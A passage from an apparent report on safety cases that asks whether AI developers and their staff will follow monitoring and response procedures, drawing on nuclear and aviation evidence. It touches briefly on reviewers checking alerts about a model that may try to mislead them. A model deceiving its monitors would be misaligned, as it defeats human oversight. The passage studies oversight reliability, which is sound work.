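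Reliable automation also makes people less attentive. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced complacency* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), volunteers flew a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it kept changing. Volunteers who had no other task caught nearly all the faults the system missed. A company that gives alert review to researchers with other deadlines should therefore expect worse results than one with a dedicated team.

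Recent medical studies support this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from a language model. One group received only correct suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The trial was small and used invented cases, but it shows that trained professionals can miss errors in fluent AI output.

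Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that Polish endoscopists, after months of regular access to an AI aid, detected precancerous growths in 22% of patients when performing colonoscopies without it, down from 28% before the aid was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, an AI company could not assume that its reviewers would do as well during a monitoring outage as they did before it had a monitor.

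Neither study involved staff checking alerts about a dangerous model that may also be trying to mislead them. The studies are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't reliably indicate how large it is at any particular company.

### Can an organisation be reliable enough?

Since the 1980s, two groups of researchers have disagreed about whether good organisation can prevent these failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so small faults interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. His main example was the Three Mile Island reactor accident.

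Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, responded by studying organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than this theory suggested. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck could halt operations without asking a superior, and was expected to do so when they saw a danger. Crews trained constantly, and in a crisis authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem.

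Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits behind this record in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They argued that reliable organisations treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, stay close to the details of daily work, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to expertise over rank. NASA did nearly the opposite on the night before the Challenger launch, when managers overruled the engineers who knew the joint best.

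The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons, whose record seemed to support the optimists because none had ever exploded by accident. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) revealed a series of close calls. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm there gave the order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan used cases like this to argue that extra safeguards, such as the alarm, can create new dangers.

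Both sides chose their cases in ways that favour their conclusions. The Berkeley group picked organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so some of the habits they found might also be common in organisations that later had disasters. Perrow started from accidents, and his theory is hard to refute because its supporters can always say that a safe plant has not run for long enough. Sagan's method is stronger because he examined a good record and found near-disasters behind it. But people did stop the fighters on the runway, which supporters of high-reliability theory can count as a success.

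The two theories also partly answer different questions. High-reliability theory is about whether people can perform hazardous work well year after year, while normal accident theory is about whether performing well is enough to prevent accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply normal accident theory to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, arguing that accidents can happen even when every part of a system meets its specification. They reject the focus on catastrophic risk from future AI that motivates Hendrycks and colleagues, but both groups draw on the Challenger disaster and conclude that AI developers need better organisations as well as better models. Both support this conclusion mainly by analogy with other industries.

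High-reliability theory offers some hope to a safety case writer who assumes that staff will follow procedures, because it suggests what evidence to look for. An assessor could ask whether a junior reviewer at an AI company has ever paused a deployment, and what happened to that reviewer afterwards. But the theory does not imply that a typical company can reach this standard. Aircraft carrier crews have had decades to refine much the same tasks and do not lose customers when they cancel a flight, whereas frontier developers change their systems every few months and compete to release them.

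Normal accident theory implies that even strong evidence of adherence would leave part of the safety case unsupported. Its advice is to change the system so that mistakes matter less, for example by making it simpler or giving people more time. RobotCorp, the fictional company whose AI-written code has to wait until it passes a set of checks, partly follows this advice. But NASA's readiness review also held every launch until managers approved it, so RobotCorp would still need to monitor whether its standard for passing the checks loosens over time.

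## How do nuclear safety cases argue that the operator will act as planned?

British nuclear safety cases must argue that operators will act as planned, which most of the AI sketches assume of developers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites, limits when a company may count an operator's action as a safety measure. According to ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, the operator must have enough time, adequate information and suitable training. An existing plant also needs written procedures for the action, and the company must assure "compliance with them".

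In an invented example, a site stores hot radioactive liquid in a tank, and the liquid will boil if cooling stops for too long. The company claims in its safety case that if the main cooling pump fails, an operator will start the backup pump within an hour. To support that claim, it needs evidence about the task, the timing, the operator and the organisation they work for.

### Finding and analysing the action

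ONR would rather not rely on the operator at all. It prefers passive protection, such as a thick wall, then equipment that starts automatically, then equipment that somebody has to start, and lastly administrative measures, such as rules and checks. Under ONR's guidance on procedures, a company that proposes an administrative measure has to show why nothing higher on the list is reasonably practicable. So the tank's designers first have to explain why the backup pump doesn't start automatically.

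If they have a good reason, they look for every human action that could affect the outcome. ONR sorts these actions by when they happen. A technician might miscalibrate the temperature alarm months before the pump fails, or an operator might cause the failure by closing the wrong valve. The claim is only about the operator's response after the failure, but a miscalibrated alarm would make it false, as would a slow operator. ONR also wants companies to consider engineers, managers and directors, who can affect safety without touching any equipment, although most of the guide's detail is about operators and maintenance staff.

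The company then has to specify who acts, what they do, what prompts them, where they do it, how, and by when. "The operator responds to the alarm" would be too vague. A task analysis breaks the response into steps: notice the alarm, rule out a false one, walk to the panel, start the pump and check the flow. At each step the analysts look for errors and violations, which ONR defines as deliberate but not malicious departures from a rule. Silencing the temperature alarm because it is usually false would be a violation. ONR points out that British courts expect employers to think about risks that aren't obvious, including people acting outside their training and procedures.

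The analysis has to describe the work as people actually do it, so walking through the task at the plant is better evidence than discussing drawings. Operating records also help, but ONR warns against relying on them alone to choose a failure rate, because people under-report their failures.

### Showing that there is enough time

For faults that develop quickly, ONR expects equipment to keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes before anyone has to act. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) starts the clock when the control room learns that protection is needed. European regulators start it at the initiating event, which can be earlier. The timeline for the tank might look like this:

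| Minutes after the pump fails | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|
| 2 | An alarm alerts the operator |
| 17 | The operator has probably diagnosed the problem and is ready to act |
| 32 | The safety case may start to count on the operator's action |
| 40 | The backup pump is running |
| 60 | The latest time at which cooling can resume safely |

The operator may start the pump at minute 17, but the safety case cannot assume that they will. That restriction leaves 15 minutes for a slow diagnosis and another 20 after the task is finished. If the diagnosis took 45 minutes instead of 15, the operator would be ready at minute 47 and finish at minute 55, with five minutes to spare. ONR recommends testing such delays to check whether a small one would have a sudden, severe effect.

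Engineers work out the deadline by modelling the plant, and use task analysis, simulation or observation to find how long people need. A company therefore can't demonstrate a margin between the two just by promising to act quickly.

ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design rule, based on the premise that people make the most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. The figure does not come from a study of how long operators take. ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

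The rule also covers only faults that the plant's designers planned for. In a severe accident, staff may be doing something they have practised only in an exercise or on a limited simulator, and ONR advises inspectors to treat claims of early action in such accidents with "considerable caution". It adds that time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one.

### Training, authority and written rules

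Next, the company has to show that a suitable person will be on duty and know what to do. Several standard conditions in every nuclear site licence cover this, and ONR summarises them in the same guide. Condition 10 requires training for anyone responsible for operations that may affect safety. Condition 12 allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to perform these duties, and Condition 26 requires the company to appoint such people to control and supervise the operations.

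Conditions 23 and 24 connect the safety case to daily work. The safety case must identify the limits within which the plant is safe, known as operating rules, and the company must make sure staff follow written operating instructions. For the tank, the maximum temperature would be an operating rule, and the steps for starting the pump would be in an operating instruction. Condition 11 covers emergency arrangements, which the company must rehearse.

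Breaching a condition of a nuclear site licence is a criminal offence, according to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated nuclear sites before the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Most of the conditions require the company to make "adequate arrangements" but let it decide the details. ONR can therefore enforce a company's own procedures, but it also has to judge whether those procedures are good enough.

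If an existing plant needs a person to act within the 30 minutes, the company has to explain why automation isn't reasonably practicable. It also has to commit to training staff regularly and monitoring their performance. ONR wants this training to emphasise decision-making, because the action may be rare, important to safety and commercially costly. This is one of the few places where ONR's guidance on operator tasks directly addresses the possibility that someone will hesitate because of the cost.

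A claim can also become outdated when something else changes. ONR considers it good practice to keep an "operator schedule", a list of every action that the safety case depends on. The schedule may also include the relevant instructions, training and people responsible. An engineer who wants to move the pump's control panel can then look up which claims the move would affect. Without the list, people might not think to check the timeline, even if the walk to the new panel took ten minutes longer.

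### The organisation behind the operator

A nuclear site needs enough staff as well as well-trained ones. Licence Condition 36, the subject of ONR's *LC 36*, requires a company to maintain adequate financial and human resources. To show that it has the people, a company keeps a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts, skills and staff numbers it needs to run the site safely. ONR has a separate guide for inspectors, *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), and the industry has its own 81-page document, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025).

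The baseline is most useful when somebody wants to change it. Condition 36 requires a company to assess any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety before making it. Before cutting the tank's night shift from three operators to two, for example, the company would have to consider whether two people could still diagnose the fault and start the pump while dealing with the other alarms. Under a similar rule, the managers in the AI example would have had to assess the effect on safety before borrowing half of the review team for a product launch.

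ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the main reference for its inspectors, has four principles on leadership and management for safety, covering leadership, capable organisation, decision-making and learning. Under these principles, directors should recognise and resolve conflicts between safety and production, and pay schemes should not reward unsafe behaviour. Companies should not delay safety decisions unnecessarily for commercial reasons, and staff should have the authority to make these decisions in time. ONR also warns that the absence of major accidents does not show that a company is controlling its risks.

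ONR also wants "active challenge", meaning that people routinely look for ways a plan could go wrong. This has to happen at board level as well as in the control room, and cover management decisions as well as technical ones. It should not come only from independent reviewers, presumably because everyone else might then stop asking questions.

The licence does require some independent challenge, however. Under Condition 13, each company must set up a nuclear safety committee to advise it on important safety matters. The company can reject the committee's advice but must notify ONR if it intends to do so, whereas NASA's managers could keep the engineers' objections to the Challenger launch to themselves.

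Directors also have personal reasons to care about safety. An earlier version of ONR's guide to safety leadership lists the laws on corporate manslaughter and on disqualifying company directors as relevant legislation.

The company doesn't have to repeat all of this for every piece of equipment. According to ONR's *Safety cases* (2026), a site-wide case may cover safety culture, management and organisational capability, though the cases for individual facilities still address these topics as appropriate. A company with several sites can also review its organisation-wide arrangements once and then examine how well each site applies them. ONR treats safety culture and staffing levels as part of the argument, since the safety case itself should consider them.

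Companies normally carry out a full review of each safety case at least every ten years. The review has to cover the organisation as well as the equipment, including the cumulative effect of staff cuts and other changes. ONR asks for a self-critical account of how arrangements work at the facility, and does not accept a description of corporate policy instead. The company also has to update the safety case between reviews as things change, because management can change a lot in ten years.

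ONR is currently simplifying much of this guidance. In June 2026 it replaced two older guides with the new one on safety cases, to remove what ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes as unnecessary complexity and detail. It then consulted on new safety assessment principles until September. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final version. ONR's draft keeps the expectations on pay and commercial delay. Shorter guidance may well be easier to use, but the draft's section on leadership omits the detailed description of active challenge. It also omits a warning that NASA's managers needed, that past success does not guarantee future success.

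### What the regulator checks for itself

ONR reads the safety case and can visit the plant to see whether the description is accurate. Its compliance inspections also check whether staff have followed the procedures that the safety case relies on. However, ONR assesses only a sample of safety cases. If it finds a serious problem, it can use Licence Condition 31 to order a company to shut down an operation.

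Other countries' systems have similar elements. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2016 standard *Leadership and Management for Safety* (GSR Part 2) requires senior managers to arrange regular assessments of leadership and safety culture, including independent ones. ONR draws on the standard in its guidance. The IAEA sets requirements for its member states to adopt, but it doesn't license plants or prosecute companies.

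The American regulator, the NRC, relies more on a common scoring system. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, companies report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors examine areas that the indicators don't cover. The NRC grades results as green, white, yellow or red by their importance for safety, and a plant with worse results gets more inspections. Inspectors also look for weaknesses that could affect the whole plant, such as a failure to find and fix problems or staff who are afraid to raise concerns. The colours make plants easy to compare, but a plant could be poorly run for years before its indicators change colour.

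### Putting a number on human failure

Many safety cases also need a probability that the operator will fail, and human reliability analysis supplies it. SPAR-H, published by the NRC in 2005 and developed at the Idaho National Laboratory, is one of the simpler methods. It starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst then multiplies this by factors for the conditions in which people work. For a diagnosis while the reactor is at power, the values include:

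| Condition | Adverse | Nominal | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate: 10 | 1 | Extra time: 0.1 |
| Stress | High: 2 | 1 | None listed |
| Procedures | Available but poor: 5 | 1 | Written around symptoms: 0.5 |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 | 1 | Good: 0.8 |

Suppose the tank's operator has barely enough time to work out what is wrong, is under high stress, has a badly written procedure and works for a company with poor work processes. The combined multiplier is 10 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 200. Multiplying 0.01 by 200 gives 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. If *N* is the nominal probability and *M* the combined multiplier, the probability of failure is

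P = NM / [N(M − 1) + 1]

This gives 2/2.99, or about 67%. If the company redesigned the tank so that the operator had extra time, the multiplier would fall to 2 and the probability of failure to about 2%. The analyst would then add the probability of a mistake in starting the pump, which has its own set of multipliers.

The "work processes" factor covers the organisation, including safety culture, planning, communication and support from management. If the company improved these from poor to good and changed nothing else, the failure probability in the original example would fall only from 67% to about 45%. For a diagnosis, the best and worst multipliers for work processes differ by a factor of 2.5, while those for extra time and barely adequate time differ by a factor of 100, so a company that wants a lower number has good reason to give its operators more time. But the small range for work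 processes would be badly misleading if management had told the operators to keep production going whatever happened, because SPAR-H has no multiplier for an operator who makes the right diagnosis and decides not to act on it.

Analysts also have to allow for connected failures, as in the earlier example of the two people who received every page. ONR expects them to adjust for direct links between actions and then to limit the reliability they claim for the whole set. The limit accounts for high workload, the organisation's culture and errors that nobody predicted. Inspectors give extra scrutiny to any probability of human failure below 1 in 100,000, for one action or several combined.

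This is a sensible defence against absurdly small numbers. It helps much less with the possibility that management never follows its policy, because no standard limit could show whether the chance of that at a given company is 10% or 0.1%.

ONR also warns that time-response curves, which resemble the lognormal curve used earlier for late corrections, "have been invalidated in at least two cases", and it prefers other methods or separate confirmation. It doesn't accept that a company can skip the analysis because the plant would meet its risk target even if the operators always failed. The company might have overlooked some possible errors, and its staff might start to treat human error as acceptable.

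### How accurate are the estimates?

Researchers tested these methods in the International HRA Empirical Study, which used a nuclear control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated emergencies, and thirteen teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without seeing the results. One emergency was a leaking tube in a steam generator. Thirteen of the fourteen crews isolated the leak in time in a simple version of this emergency, but only seven did in a more complicated version.

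In one variation, a relief valve stayed partly open after the crews had tried to close it. None of the seven crews whose display wrongly showed the valve as closed blocked the leak within five minutes, while all seven crews with a correct display did. Training and procedures can do little for an operator whose instruments give the wrong information, so ONR allows a safety case to claim an operator action only if the operator will have adequate information.

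The analysts were better at explaining what would make a task difficult than at predicting how often crews would fail. Their estimates of the probability of failure for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and no method was clearly the best. A later American study found that teams using the same method could also reach quite different answers, so some of the disagreement came from the analysts' judgement about the task rather than from the method.

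The tests were also too small to check the low probabilities that safety cases often use. If none of fourteen crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of trials. Experts at the Nuclear Energy Agency identified the lack of data on human performance as a significant challenge in 2004 (OECD NEA, 2015).

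Simulator studies, like drills, also provide little evidence about whether an ordinary shift would do the task after years of false alarms or with money at stake. This is a good reason to use the numbers mainly to find weak points, such as a misleading display or a rushed diagnosis.

### THORP: a leak that staff could have found

THORP was a plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, that dissolved used nuclear fuel in nitric acid to recover uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 a camera inspection showed that a broken pipe had spilled about 83 cubic metres of this liquid onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The pipe had probably begun to leak in 2004. The spilled liquid contained roughly 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium.

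The designers had lined the cell with stainless steel to hold any leak. But the operating company relied on its staff to notice a leak early by watching the level in the cell's sump, responding to alarms and taking regular samples. The level instrument wasn't working properly, and staff had got used to its alarms. They also failed to follow up samples that contained uranium. They finally looked inside the cell after records showed that some nuclear material was missing.

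HSE's investigators found that ignoring alarms and departing from some operating instructions had become normal. Many people at the plant also thought a serious leak was unlikely in such a modern facility. Every part of the argument for early detection existed on paper, including the instrument, the sampling schedule and the written instruction.

The company pleaded guilty in 2006 to breaching three licence conditions and paid a fine of £500,000. Two of them, Condition 24 on following written instructions and Condition 27 on keeping safety equipment in good working order, are among the conditions that would support the claim about the tank. HSE required better leak detection and responses to alarms, and did not let the plant restart until 2007.

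The leak injured nobody because the steel lining held. This is good evidence for ONR's preference for passive protection, since the lining contained the leak for months while the staff who should have been checking did not notice it. The lining may also have hidden the staff's lapse, as Rasmussen's account of layered protection would predict, because a leak that stayed inside the cell caused no obvious trouble.

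### Davis-Besse: the company and the regulator both waited

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in it about the size of a football. Boric acid, which is dissolved in the reactor's cooling water, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to contain the reactor's pressure, was still holding back the water.

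The NRC relied on the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, to look for leaks at each refuelling shutdown, remove any boric acid and investigate where it came from. Plant staff found deposits on the reactor's lid during several of these shutdowns but left some in place, partly because the structure around the lid made it hard to reach. In 1990, engineers had proposed cutting larger openings for inspection, but the company kept postponing the work. Rust particles were also clogging the filters of radiation monitors inside the reactor building, and staff changed the filters every few days without finding the source of the rust.

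In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of plants of this type for information about cracked nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy preferred to wait for its planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare the company the cost had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC a misleading account of its earlier inspections, and in a 2006 settlement it admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements.

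The NRC had the power to shut the plant, a specific technical reason to do so and a draft order, but it still compromised on the shutdown date. Until the discovery, the plant's performance indicators had all been green. The NRC's own review found that it had failed to connect information it already had or to follow up on what other plants had learned about boric acid.

The NRC then made inspections of reactor lids mandatory. It fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million and kept the plant closed until March 2004. As a condition of restarting, the company had to pay for independent assessments of its operations, engineering, problem-solving and safety culture for five years. In 2006 the NRC also made safety culture a more explicit part of the Reactor Oversight Process, so that it could ask a poorly performing plant for an assessment or carry out its own.

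These changes deal with the right problem, but they work best after a plant has started to perform badly. Davis-Besse seemed to be performing well, so the NRC might not have asked for an assessment there even under the new rules.

### What remains a matter of trust

For the tank, a nuclear company could argue strongly that a trained operator can start the pump in time, because nearly every part of that argument is testable. It could also offer reasonable evidence that staff usually follow the instruction, if inspectors compare the paperwork with the plant. At THORP, an inspector would have learned more from a few old samples and one faulty instrument than from the written procedures.

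The argument is weakest where obeying the procedure costs a lot of money. An inspector can draw good questions from ONR's principles on pay, commercial pressure and challenge, but nobody has shown how to turn the answers into a probability that a director will close a profitable plant. The operator's record on small, routine actions does not settle the question either, since a company can start its backup pumps promptly for twenty years and still put off an expensive inspection.

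ONR keeps checking whether a company is well organised, rather than establishing it once and relying on it. *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that ONR's 2026 annual report judged the British industry safe and secure, but found that improvements in leadership had "not yet been sufficiently embedded". ONR kept the Hartlepool power station under "significantly enhanced regulatory attention" for safety. This supervision makes up for some of what the safety case cannot prove, but only if the company tells the regulator the truth and the regulator is willing to make the company stop.

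## How does aviation show that its organisations follow procedures?

Civil aviation regulators approve organisations as well as aircraft, and then keep inspecting them. Civil aviation rarely uses a single document to argue that people will follow procedures. Explicit safety cases are common mainly in air traffic management and military flying. Many airlines also measure how often crews follow the rules on ordinary flights, so aviation has much better data on this than nuclear power or AI does.

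A new type of airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules. An American manufacturer also needs a production certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to build the aircraft. The FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation, so it authorises some manufacturers to make many of the official findings themselves. The employees who make these findings act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. European regulators approve design organisations, which must have their own independent checks that a design complies with the rules.

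Production similarly depends on the company's internal controls. A certificate holder must run a quality system that covers documents, suppliers, faulty parts, inspections and internal audits, among other things. The FAA can check only a little of this itself. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), an accident report from the National Transportation Safety Board, records that in 2023 the FAA had five inspectors for 737 production at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, which was building 30 to 38 aircraft a month. A production certificate therefore assumes that the company will keep following its own manual, and the FAA tests this assumption by sampling.

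### Safety management systems

Regulators also require many aviation companies to have a safety management system (SMS), so that they look for hazards themselves instead of waiting for an inspector. The international standard is ICAO's *Annex 19* (2016), from the United Nations' aviation agency. It covers airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and manufacturers, among others. An SMS has four components, shown here for an invented airline that wants to cut the time its aircraft spend at the gate from 45 minutes to 35:

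| Component | What the company has to do | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Set safety goals and decide who is accountable for them | The chief executive names a manager who can cancel the new schedule |
| Safety risk management | Look for hazards, assess the risks and choose controls | Before the change, staff work out which checks crews might rush |
| Safety assurance | Monitor whether the controls work | Analysts compare the number of skipped checks before and after |
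| Safety promotion | Train staff and communicate with them | Pilots learn how to report that they are running out of time |

Safety assurance is the most relevant component here because it requires the company to find out whether people follow its policy. ICAO's *Safety Management* says that the agency adopted an amendment to Annex 19 in June 2025 and expected it to apply from 26 November 2026. The amended standard has a chapter on developing what *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) calls safety intelligence.

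American airlines already needed a safety management system (SMS) when FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and air tour operators and to many manufacturers. NAFA's *FAA Issues SMS Rules for Part 135 Operators* reports that the rule covers 65 design and production companies, 15 of which had already begun to set up an SMS voluntarily. Most of these companies, including Boeing, have until 2027 to comply. The safety policy must now include a code of ethics, but a company could write one quickly, so an assessor would learn more from seeing a change that the company cancelled because of its own risk assessment.

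### An air traffic safety case

Under European Union rules, an air traffic service consists of people, procedures and equipment. A provider that wants to change any of them has to argue that the changed service will be safe and stay safe, and has to specify what it will monitor to check this.

A good example predates these rules. Until January 2002, aircraft flying above 29,000 feet over Europe had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, wanted to halve this distance to make room for more flights. Its target was at most five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation, whatever caused the loss. Half of this allowance was for technical errors in holding height, and the other half left room for human mistakes, such as a pilot climbing to the wrong level.

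Eurocontrol argued separately that the concept was safe, that each country would implement it properly and that the night of the switchover would not endanger traffic. It based its claims about staff on training for controllers and pilots and on simulations with controllers. There were also procedures for failures. For instance, a pilot whose altimeter system failed had to tell the controller, who would then restore the 2,000-foot gap.

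After the change, Eurocontrol wrote another safety case using operational data. Ground stations measured the true heights of passing aircraft, and controllers reported aircraft that had strayed from their assigned levels. Analysts used both to estimate the risk again, so the estimate would rise if staff followed procedures less often than expected. In the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, nothing comparable would update the claim that the developer acts within a month.

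This monitoring has a weakness, because it depends partly on people reporting their own and their colleagues' mistakes. If a control centre reports no deviations all year, its staff may be following procedures very well, or they may have stopped reporting deviations.

### Observers on ordinary flights

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used their teamwork training on normal flights. Examiners already flew with crews, but pilots behave well in front of an examiner. Delta and the University of Texas therefore designed a different kind of observation, which became the line operations safety audit (LOSA). Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) describe the method in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*.

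An observer sits behind the pilots on a scheduled flight and records the problems they face, the errors they make and how they handle both. The observer doesn't record names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse to be observed without giving a reason, and if many refuse, the airline should suspend the audit. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the results to discipline pilots. Most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline. Both sides approve them, and they train for five days. Afterwards, a group of airline staff checks the records against the airline's written procedures, since an observer might have recorded an error when a pilot omitted a call that the airline doesn't require.

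These precautions address the worry that pilots will "fake good performance", as Klinect and colleagues put it. The researchers knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over anything seen on the first 2,200 flights.

By 2013 the archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines, according to *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013). Observers had recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights. Typical examples were running a checklist from memory and omitting an altitude call. Crews with no intentional departures made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight. Those with one departure made 3.9, and those with two or more made 7.5.

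Skipping procedures may cause some of these errors, or careless crews may both skip more procedures and make more errors. The flights in each group had about the same number of outside problems, such as bad weather, so flight difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference.

The 49% is also uncertain because observers have to infer intent. If a crew misses the same call four or five times in one phase of flight, observers count this as one intentional departure, though the crew may just have forgotten. On the other hand, some pilots probably behave better when watched. Others openly discuss breaking a procedure in front of the observer, which suggests they consider it normal.

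LOSA can also show whether an airline improves. Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996, retrained its pilots and repeated the audit in 2000. Approaches that didn't meet its standards fell by 70%. This figure comes from Continental's own training manager, and there was no comparison airline, but it is much better evidence than a record of who attended the course. The LOSA archive doesn't identify individual airlines, so a passenger can learn how often crews in general depart from procedure but can't look up a particular carrier.

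### A rule that crews follow 3% of the time

Aviation's rule on unstable approaches resembles a developer's response policy quite closely. An approach is unstable if, close to the ground, the aircraft is too fast, descending too steeply or out of line with the runway. The crew is then supposed to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Going around takes extra fuel and time, and the landing would usually have been fine.

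About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around on about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). The Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) archive has similar rates. In 87% of its unstable approaches, the crew continued to an uneventful landing, and in another 10% the aircraft landed long, short or well off the centreline.

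*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) used surveys of pilots and managers to look for reasons. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic and underestimated the risk. Managers were mostly disengaged and didn't see the landings as a serious problem either. Because so many landings were uneventful, crews and managers had little to correct this impression, much like NASA's managers before Challenger.

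The pilots had a point, though, because crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, so going around isn't always safer than landing. Blajev and Curtis proposed new criteria that pilots might take more seriously. The project's reviewers recommended a trial in normal operations before anyone adopted the new criteria, which would help avoid changing the rule just because people break it.

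Their estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents is less convincing. They seem to get it by multiplying the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of *runway excursions* that a go-around could have prevented (83%). But not every approach or landing accident is a runway excursion.

If the developer in the earlier shutdown example responded to only 3% of the problems it caught, the risk would be 40% instead of 2%, even if every failure were independent. An AI developer may well do better than that, because withdrawing a product is a rare decision that many people would discuss, whereas a pilot has seconds to decide. However, withdrawing a product would also cost far more than a go-around. The 3% figure mainly shows that crews can almost never follow a rule that is written down, taught and widely endorsed. Without data from ordinary flights,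 an airline could have cited the rule in a safety case for years.

To improve compliance, Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set a target rate and talk to the crew after every unstable landing, without punishing them. They think automatic warnings in the cockpit might help most. Some airlines in the LOSA archive had greatly reduced unstable approaches themselves, to under 1%. These airlines typically required crews to be stable by 1,500 feet, which is earlier than usual, and talked to those who weren't.

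### Flight recorders and confidential reports

Observers see only a small sample of flights, but recorders capture nearly all of them. In flight data monitoring, an airline routinely downloads the data from its recorders and uses software to look for unusual events, such as a late descent. International standards require airlines to do this for their larger aircraft.

The investigation of a 2014 crash produced an unusually clear measurement of how often a crew followed procedure. A business jet failed to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, because its flight controls were locked, and all seven people on board died. A check before take-off, in which the crew moves the controls fully in each direction, would have revealed the lock. Investigators found that the crew had not done the complete check on 98% of their previous 175 take-offs.

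NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) then examined data from 143,756 business flights by other crews and operators. Crews did only part of the check on 15.6% of flights and none of it on 2.0%. The crash had little effect on these rates. The share of flights without a full check was 17.7% before the final accident report and 17.6% in the three months after it. The share with no check at all fell by about half after the crash, but one month with a very high rate in early 2013 had raised the earlier average, and by the end of 2015 the rate was back at 2.0%.

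The true rate among business operators may be higher, because only 1% of them had flight data monitoring and those operators were probably more careful than the rest. The result also depends on how the analysts defined a full movement of the controls. A crew that moved the rudder most of the way would count as having done a partial check.

A recorder also can't show why a crew skipped a check, so aviation collects confidential reports too. The United States set up its system in 1976, after a crash near Washington killed 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

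NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, which gives pilots a good reason to report. The reports reveal problems that no one has thought to measure, but they can't be used to calculate how often those problems occur, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. If an AI company received twice as many internal reports this year, its staff might be skipping more procedures or might just trust the reporting system more.

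All three methods also mostly measure people who fly or handle aircraft, and none involves observing the meetings where executives decide whether to delay a delivery.

### Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft that everyone thought was safe

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case should have identified this hazard. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

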